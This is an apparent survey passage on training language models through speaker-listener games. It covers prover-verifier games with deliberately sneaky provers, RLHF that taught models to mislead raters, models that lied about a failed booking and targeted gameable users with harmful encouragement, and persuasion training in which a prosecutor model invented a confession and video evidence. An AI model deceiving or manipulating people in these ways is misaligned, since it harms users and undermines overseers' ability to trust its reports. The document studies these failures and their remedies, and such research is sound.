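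In Crawford and Sobel's theory, a listener who can't check anything should ignore a speaker who always wants the listener to hold the same belief. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier can check part of what it hears. In one experiment, the verifier had to answer a yes-or-no question about the colour of a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares. It could examine only part of the grid, and the prover told it where to look. When the answer was yes, the prover learned to send the location of the plus. When the answer was no, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and said no.

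The theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science, has two standards for such a system:

- Completeness: if the answer is yes, some prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, no prover can convince the verifier.

Soundness is hard to test because it must hold even against provers that nobody has trained. High accuracy during training doesn't establish it, since the verifier may have learned to recognize some habit of its own prover that reveals the answer. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier, then trained the prover further against it and also searched directly for messages that would make it accept false claims. On the plus-sign task, the verifier almost never accepted a false claim under either attack. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover, as in a reference game, accepted all of them.

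The order in which the players commit to a strategy matters too. Suppose the prover goes first, and half the correct answers are yes. If its messages distinguish the two cases, the verifier will learn to give "yes" almost no probability when the answer is no, and the prover's loss will be very large. If its messages carry no information, the verifier can only give "yes" a 50% probability, and the prover's loss is 0.69 every time. The prover therefore does best by sending uninformative messages, which the researchers call flooding the zone.

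If the verifier goes first, the prover must respond to a strategy that already requires evidence. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to its strategy before seeing the problem, the stable outcomes (Stackelberg equilibria) are exactly the complete and sound ones. If both choose at once, there is also a bad equilibrium in which the prover's messages are uninformative and the verifier ignores them.

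### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, adapts the game to grade-school maths. Both players were language models from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prover now has to choose an answer as well as argue for it, so the researchers prompted the same model to play two roles. The helpful prover should write convincing solutions that are correct, and the sneaky prover should write convincing solutions that are wrong. A program compares each final answer with the known one, so the method needs ground-truth labels.

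Completeness now means that the helpful prover's solutions are always right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind.

In the theoretical version, the verifier's reward is the negative of its average classification error on an equal mix of helpful and sneaky solutions. The prover's reward is r(v, q). Here v is the verifier's score for the solution, from 0 to 1, and q is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward must meet two conditions:

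- Any solution that suits the role earns more than any solution that doesn't.
- Among solutions that suit the role, a higher score from the verifier earns more.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first, the equilibria are again exactly the complete and sound outcomes. A verifier that goes first will choose a strategy with no errors if one exists. If that strategy accepted some wrong solution, the sneaky prover would switch to that solution and the verifier would make an error. If the helpful prover gave a wrong answer, it would gain by switching to a right one.

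The theorem assumes that the prover can produce any solution to any problem, and its proof relies on a perfect verifier. Real language models can't meet either condition. Training also changes the models in small steps, with no guarantee that they reach an equilibrium.

Even a perfect equilibrium wouldn't guarantee legibility. Correctness depends only on the final answer, so a verifier that could solve every problem itself would be complete and sound even if the prover's reasoning were unreadable. The verifier's weakness pushes the prover towards readable solutions, but also keeps the verifier from being perfect.

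### One problem through a round

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives this example problem: Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, and Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. How old is the father? The answer is 45.

Each round begins by training the verifier on solutions to a separate set of problems. Half of the solutions are right and half are wrong, and they were written by the original prover and by provers from earlier rounds. For a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, training increases ln σ(V(right) − V(wrong)), where V is the verifier's score and σ turns the difference into a probability. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.

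The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover with reinforcement learning and a small KL penalty. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the verifier's scores are measured from the batch average. A solution with an above-average score earns that score if it suits the role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. Suppose the prover writes these four solutions to the problem about Shawna's father:

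| Solution | Answer | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and right | 45 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Clear but wrong | 36 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Muddled but right | 45 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Muddled and wrong | 75 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

This reward violates the theorem's first condition. The helpful prover loses more reward for a muddled right answer than for a clear wrong one. It also gains nothing by making a wrong answer sound doubtful, so the game leaves the verifier to judge confidence.

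Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because it worked better than an alternative that met both conditions. The alternative gave the verifier's score to any solution that suited the prover's role and a fixed penalty to the rest. With that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, and a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can then learn to recognise the style instead of checking the maths. With the reward in the table, the small model's AUROC was near 1 at the end of the first round, but only about 0.5 in the last.

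The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again. Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the verifier's training data changes.

### How the players change

In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By round 3, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so to find the mistake, a reader has to go back to the question and notice that Shawna is three times Aliya's age, not five times.

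Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 grade small portions of the sneaky solutions. Over the rounds, the average grade rose, but the lowest grade in each solution stayed very low. The solutions still contained flaws, but these were becoming confined to one spot in otherwise sound work.

The verifier became harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers only to attack it, using three different rewards, and the attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack for as long as the researchers ran them, but one with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

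A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and the solutions became rambling nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. A large verifier may also be able to work out the answer alone, which would remove the pressure on the prover to explain it.

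The helpful prover solved more problems in later rounds, and its solutions stayed coherent. A prover trained only on correct answers became even more accurate, but it began solving each question in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

### The test with people

The main human study had 75 raters, who made 15,983 judgments. They had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right, without a calculator or scratch paper. The solutions, balanced between right and wrong, came from the starting model, two stages of correctness-only training, and the helpful prover after each round. The researchers excluded four raters whose accuracy was no better than chance, and problems that a prover always got right or always got wrong.

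When a model was trained only for correctness, raters judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. Raters became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds of the game. By the end, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were as easy to judge, but no easier.

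The wrong solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the study didn't test whether people could resist deliberate deception. The evidence on that comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten raters had a minute per solution. They judged most sneaky solutions fairly well, but their accuracy fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue alone could produce this decline, so the finding is much weaker than the one for the helpful prover.

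If both findings hold, a small model can apparently stand in for a hurried person, at least on simple maths. The verifier was trained without human judgments, yet solutions that were easier for it to check were also easier for people, and flaws that were harder for it to catch were also harder for people. In ShapeWorld, by contrast, the speaker's messages worked only on the listener it was trained with.

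The same transfer makes the method risky, because practice at fooling the verifier also seems to make the prover better at fooling people. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) warn in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that these games depend on training a powerful prover to mislead, which could lead to the manipulation of humans. The helpful and sneaky provers share weights, so a company that released the helpful one would also release the sneaky one, and a user might find a prompt that triggers the sneaky behaviour. Training the roles as separate models would avoid this, though the sneaky model would still exist. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using it to generate subtle errors for training models that criticise solutions.

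The listener may be able to get difficult practice without a trained deceiver. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a system in which one model searches for evidence and another answers from it. The researchers add noise to the evidence instead of training a sneaky searcher. But they want to prevent the answering model from declining to answer when the evidence is good enough. Random noise is probably a poor substitute for a deceiver when the aim is to stop a listener from accepting false claims.

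The deceiver seems to be necessary in the maths game. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version with no roles, which rewarded the prover only for its score from the verifier. In each round, the prover eventually learned to get high scores for wrong answers, and these went into the next verifier's training data. The verifiers became somewhat more robust, but the pilot raters were no better at judging the solutions in later rounds.

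### The legibility tax

The helpful prover got about 60% of problems right, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only on correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half the improvement from correctness-only training.

One likely cause is that the prover has to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another turn its working into a readable solution. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator keeps the solver's answer in its faithful role and argues for a wrong answer in its sneaky role. Kim and Lee prove that the game's equilibria are the outcomes in which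 the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Standard prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Almost no accuracy is lost now, but the translator had little chance to lose any, because its prompt contains the solver's final answer and tells it to end with that answer. It did so on 99.8% of the test problems. The more important question is whether the solutions became easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people.

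Their sample outputs are not reassuring. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation calculated today's figure as 126 and then wrote "Answer: 168". The sneaky translation also calculated 126, but wrote "Answer: 126". The faithful version is short and tidy, but it leaves out the addition that would show a reader why 168 is correct.

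The low score for the standard game should also be interpreted cautiously. Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI did, with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. They also changed several details of the game and stopped it after four rounds. They acknowledge that much of the lost accuracy may have come from making the prover write its proof without any space to reason first. If so, letting it reason first might recover much of that accuracy without a separate translator.

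Separating the solver from the translator creates a problem for honesty, because a faithful translator must argue for the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In the theoretical game, its reward is then higher if the verifier accepts the answer, so both translators are rewarded for deceiving the verifier. The reward used in training reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. A convincing translation of a wrong answer loses points in proportion to how far its score is above average, but with four translations per batch, this loss can't exceed about 1.7. A translation that scores below average loses 2, so the translator still does better by being more convincing than average.

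Evidence from newer models suggests that the tension between accuracy and legibility persists but isn't inevitable. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models partial reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning, more accurate models tended to be slightly less useful to the small ones (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The study only compared existing models, so it doesn't show how legibility training would affect their accuracy.

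### What one message can't prove

In the games above, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that this limits Anil and colleagues' game to a class of problems called NP, in which every "yes" answer has a proof that is easy to check. If the verifier can ask questions over several rounds, the limit rises to PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger.

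*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), which tests language models as provers, uses a standard example to show why it helps a verifier to ask questions. A prover claims that two networks of points and lines have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks which network it came from. If the structures differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The verifier can therefore become almost certain that the structures differ without being able to compare the networks itself.

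Hammond and Adam-Day also show that Anil and colleagues' theorem fails when they relax its restrictions on the players. An equilibrium may then be unsound, and a sound system may not be an equilibrium. Their own protocol makes the verifier minimise its worst-case error instead of its average error, because soundness requires the worst-case error to be low. If a prover can fool a verifier every time on one problem in a hundred and never on the others, the average error is 1% but the worst-case error is 100%.

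Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on computer code, using GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a program met its specification or contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The best were their own protocol, in which the verifier questions one prover over several rounds, and their two-prover version of it, which each gained about 11%. But a change to the training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so part of the gain reflected a weak baseline. The experiments also used simpler training than the theory requires, and Hammond and Adam-Day caution that the guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over to trained models.

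Single-prover systems have a further limit on tasks that depend on human judgment. Deciding whether a long contract is acceptable, for instance, may require someone to judge every passage. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no single-prover system can efficiently check all computations of this kind. The paper shows that efficient checking with a single prover becomes possible if the result is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small share of the judgments are wrong.

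A simplified example shows why. Suppose a verdict depends on 1,000 human judgments and changes only if at least 50 of them are wrong. A dishonest prover must falsify at least 50 judgments, and a verifier that checks 60 at random will miss them all less than 5% of the time. If a single judgment can change the verdict, the prover needs to falsify only one, and the verifier will miss it 94% of the time with the same number of checks. Debate between two provers, covered later, is the better-known way around this limit, but it relies on one of them being truthful.

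Human verifiers also make mistakes, and *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves bounds on the resulting errors. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 60% chance of passing ten checks. Smaller checks help if they are easy enough to offset the errors added by doing more of them. The theory assumes that someone can say how likely each check is to expose a false claim, which is simple for a random entry in a timetable but difficult for an argument in ordinary prose.

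### Larger models and other subjects

*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends these ideas from maths to images. A helpful prover selects features that point to the right label, while an adversarial one selects features meant to mislead. The verifier can meet the soundness standard by answering "reject" instead of choosing a label when the evidence is misleading. This lets the verifier, as the listener, express doubt, but it gives the speaker no way to do so.

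The tests with the largest models involve no training. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged individual claims. The verifier accepted 77% of the answers without revision. Of these, 84.2% were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. With GPT-5.4 as prover and GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, the verifier accepted only 43% of the answers without revision, but 97.6% of those were right.

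On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, some weaker pairs of models did much worse. The verifier's acceptance was a weak sign that an answer was right, and in some cases accepted answers were less accurate than rejected ones. The researchers attribute this to verifiers that know too little about the subject to challenge the prover well. Training might help, but no one has yet shown that the gains from grade-school maths carry over to questions this far beyond the verifier's ability.

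## Rewarding the approval of human raters

The maths games depend on a program that has every correct answer. Most requests to a chatbot have no such answer key, so developers often reward models for the answers people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In listener-speaker terms, the rater is the listener and the rater's approval is the whole reward, with no ground-truth label to correct it.

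### From raters' choices to a trained speaker

RLHF has three steps. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices, usually with this formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters choose A 55% of the time, A's score is 0.2 higher than B's. Finally, developers train the speaker to write high-scoring answers, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the starting model.

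Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how a bias passes through this chain. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Their starting point is a standard result about the best policy under a KL penalty:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(β × r) ÷ a constant

A weaker KL penalty means a larger β, which can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the speaker. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user the other 70%. Raters slightly prefer agreement, choosing it in 55% of comparisons. The trained speaker then agrees 54% of the time with β at 5, 76% with β at 10, and 96% with β at 20.

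Shapira and colleagues show that training can make a model agree with false beliefs more often, even when corrections score higher on average. Strong optimisation favours the highest scores, so a few very appealing sycophantic answers may be enough to cause this. But if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has little to amplify. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and this changed the speaker's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. This only works if developers know which habit to penalise, and they won't know about an error that raters consistently miss.

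Such errors increase the speaker's reward. Suppose the speaker is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval of 60%. The speaker could raise this to 70% by being right 75% of the time. It could also stay at 50% accuracy and make its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them. The reward is the same, so training will tend to find whichever change is easier. If the questions are too hard for the speaker, only the second is possible.

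### Raters who accept more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The speaker, Llama-2-7B, chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The second task used programming problems from the APPS benchmark. The speaker, Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote a Python program for each problem, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

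They tried three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY answers.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- For programming, the speaker earned a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests, and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward imitates how people check code. In a pilot, raters wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and their verdicts correlated more strongly with passing the two easiest tests (0.59) than with passing the full set (0.49).

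The researchers then had people judge answers to 250 questions per task from each speaker, before and after training. For reading, 35 raters had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the speaker they were judging.

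| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows the raters' false positive rate on questions that both versions of the speaker got wrong. It rose by 24.1 points for reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programming. Accuracy hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the result for the general reward model, reports a change of −1.8 points.

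The raters weren't careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and spent slightly longer on the trained speaker's programs than on the original speaker's. Individually, 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading conditions made more errors after the speaker's training, as did 90% in programming.

The speaker's wrong answers were better argued after training. On the reading task, it invented evidence both before and after training, but before training that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or supported the other answer. The trained speaker defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated economic statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained speaker also picked out real sentences that seemed to support the wrong answer, and was less likely to switch from defending one option to defending the other.

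In programming, the trained speaker wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. It also avoided the obvious crashes that raters looked for first. In one case, the original speaker's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let raters see that it had missed a condition. The trained speaker's program passed only 32.6%. Raters couldn't follow it, so they wrote three tests of their own, and it passed all three.

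Wen and colleagues also trained speakers on the true labels instead of simulated rater approval. Accuracy improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with simulated approval. This fits the result from LACIE, whose training compares the listener's response with the known answer and led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

### A dispute over the reward

It is uncertain whether ordinary RLHF would have produced these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were given the question, the two options and the speaker's argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

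The code also cut out most of the passage during training, leaving the speaker about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, this was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. With the general reward model, the speaker's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, and guessing between the two options would give 50%. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained speaker chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The speaker had little chance of earning more reward by being right, so it could only earn more by becoming more persuasive.

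They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the speaker and the reward model. They also switched to a newer speaker, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In another run they kept the new speaker and prompts but withheld the passage again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues attribute the entire original effect to the missing passage, but this second run suggests the older model or its prompts also contributed.

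Their experiment used no human raters, so it doesn't settle whether people would be misled. A speaker that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. They also didn't rerun the task-specific reward or the programming task. In that task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger one, though it depends on only ten raters, and the rise in their individual error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

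Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critique's original version on the forum LessWrong. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long article either. They add that truncation is common in popular training software and that companies with less computing power may have the same problem. They still claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that "intentionality is a spectrum".

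The reply reasonably defends a reward model that can't check everything. It is less convincing about the speaker, since a developer who wanted correct answers would let the speaker read the passage. The original paper also presents its training as a standard pipeline. An appendix table shows that the reward models' inputs omit the passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the consequences.

The study still shows that persuasion learned from a flawed reward model can work on people, even when they have the passage in front of them. An effect this large is probably limited to cases where neither the speaker nor the reward model can find the right answer. Such cases may become more common as people ask models harder questions, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

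### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that approval can reward deception, and note that it has done so in deployed systems trained on user feedback. A model may have a good deal of information about a user, but it usually has none about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training on paid ratings can teach it only tricks that work on raters in general.

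*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. The main speaker was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, trained the speaker on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

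Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the speaker tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool's output and gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the speaker learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage gambling, theft and drug use when users wanted encouragement.

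Most real users wouldn't reward that kind of encouragement, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning they rated harmful validation highly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the speaker learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

It recognised them from notes about each user at the start of the conversation. For gameable users, the notes described traits such as trusting the chatbot too readily. Williams and colleagues then varied the clues, using equal numbers of gameable and other users:

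- Without any notes, the speaker could often tell the groups apart from how users described their problems. When the descriptions were very similar, it struggled in a single exchange but managed with two.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to rely on how the conversation developed. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
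- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, it learned to target users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, possibly because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible.

The colour experiment shows that the speaker needs only a clue that predicts who will give a high rating, and doesn't need to understand why that person is vulnerable. But the clue must be strong when gameable users are rare. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much reward from a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. The reply then increases expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. The notes in the main experiment separated the groups very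 clearly, but real users may be harder to tell apart.

Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained speaker scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the speaker learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

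No real users took part, and some details were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but they don't show how many people would reward it. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

### Asking for approval after the consequences

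A user who believes a false booking confirmation will be much less pleased with it after learning at the airport that it was false. RLHS, the method Liang and colleagues used to train the shopping assistant described earlier, therefore delays the customer's rating until the outcome is known.

The assistant could see every product's features, so missing information can't explain why it misled customers when they rated it straight away. This makes it a useful comparison with the QuALITY experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a marketplace test. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the highest satisfaction rating, but the model also made more unverified claims and more often misled people with statements that were literally true.

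Liang and colleagues explain the problem by comparing two estimates of how well the customer will do. An immediate rating depends on the customer's own expectations, which the assistant's words have shaped. A hindsight rating depends on an outcome simulated by a model that hasn't seen the conversation, so the assistant can affect that rating mainly by changing what the customer chooses.

The simulation doesn't have to come from a better-informed model. The researchers compared outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B with those simulated by the assistant's own model, the much smaller Llama-2-7B. In the table, a purchase scores −1 if the product fails the customer's requirement and up to 1, depending on the price, if the product meets it. Buying nothing scores 0.

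| When the simulated customer rates the assistant | Average rating (−1 to 1) | Average value of purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Straight away | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome from the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customers were extremely satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. Most of the improvement from training with hindsight remained when the assistant's own model supplied the outcomes. That model makes more mistakes, but they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't earn reward by causing them. Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On tests of made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 44% accuracy before training, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after training with hindsight.

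Self-simulation protects against exaggeration better than against honest error. If a model wrongly believes that a medicine is safe, the patients it simulates will recover, and it will earn reward for recommending the medicine. The shopping task hardly tests this weakness, because the simulator mostly has to check whether a product has a listed feature. The protection would also weaken if developers trained the simulator on the same reward as the speaker, since the model could then earn more reward by predicting good outcomes.

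Hindsight also has to cover enough of the later consequences. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from cutting the simulation short shrinks as it covers more steps, but the error can be large when it covers only a few. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, a ten-step simulation leaves out 35% of the total weight. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking or gambling. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to play down the risks even though these users had already seen a consequence of its advice when they rated it, because the harm would have come later.

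## Rewarding a shift in the listener's beliefs

Some games reward persuasion directly instead of relying on raters' approval, which an answer can win without persuading them. The listener states how likely it thinks a claim is to be true, the speaker argues for the claim, and the speaker's reward is the change in the listener's probability, called the belief shift. If the listener goes from 30% to 80%, the speaker gets a reward of 0.5, whether or not the claim is true.

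Researchers use several versions of this reward. *ToMAP* (2025) scores each argument by how much it changes the listener's agreement with the claim, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) combines a reward for reaching the speaker's goal with one based on the listener's beliefs during the conversation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment on how well models persuade people, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, in which training methods mattered more than model size alone.

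### A prosecutor and a trusting juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examines what else a speaker learns from this reward. Its game uses criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The speaker plays the prosecutor and the listener plays a juror. The prosecutor sees a summary of the case and a fixed list of evidence, and argues for conviction over three turns. After each turn, the juror replies and states its probability that the defendant is guilty. The fixed list makes it possible to detect facts the prosecutor invents, which is much harder when a speaker can bring in any facts.

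The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases and kept another 100 for testing. The juror was a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It came in a neutral version, which starts with a 50% belief in guilt, and a stubborn version, which starts at 10% and has instructions to demand overwhelming proof. The reward is:

final belief in guilt − initial belief in guilt + 0.1 × format score

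The format score rewarded the prosecutor for putting its reasoning and argument in the required layout. Training consisted of 100 steps of reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the defendant was really guilty. The prosecutor's instructions tell it to be honest, but the reward doesn't enforce this, and the juror can't either because it never sees the evidence list. The juror's instructions say that the prosecutor wants a conviction and may leave things out, but also that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true, so the juror has little reason to suspect a forgery.

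### More persuasion and more invention

With the stubborn juror, both models reached an average belief shift of 0.86 after training. Before it, Qwen3-4B had averaged 0.49 and Qwen3-8B 0.37. By the end of training, a juror that began a game 10% sure of guilt therefore ended it 96% sure on average. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

In one case, Ackerman and Gutteridge were charged with stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In its first turn as prosecutor, the trained Qwen3-4B relied mostly on real evidence, such as a constable finding the clothes under a bed. The juror's belief rose to 45%, but the juror objected that there was no eyewitness or confession. In the next turn, the prosecutor responded to these objections by inventing a confession in Gutteridge's handwriting and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was on the list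 of evidence, and surveillance video didn't exist in the period the records cover.

The researchers had a model check each game for 42 persuasion tactics, 11 of which they classed as misaligned. Some distort the facts, for instance by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. Others are coercive, such as telling the juror what probability to believe, misstating the burden of proof or making threats. The number of different misaligned tactics per game rose by more than 25%. This increase is much smaller than that in fabricated claims, partly because a tactic counts only once per game however often the prosecutor uses it.

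Training against a more sceptical juror led to more fabrication. Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all of them after training against the stubborn one. This is probably because a juror that demands decisive proof, but can't check whether the proof exists, makes honest arguments less rewarding while leaving forgery as effective as before.

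The researchers also tested the prosecutors outside the courtroom, as a seller persuading someone to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. Both models invented substantially more claims than before training, even though they hadn't been trained on either task, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. A 14-billion-parameter model behaved similarly in the courtroom. All these models are small, but Wei and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, used misaligned tactics on suppliers to get better prices.

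The classification is lenient in some ways. It counts 31 tactics as acceptable, including time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and cues that work without the listener noticing. It also has no category for leaving out evidence that favours the defendant, so a prosecutor could avoid all 11 misaligned tactics and still give a misleading account.

### Which tactics move the juror

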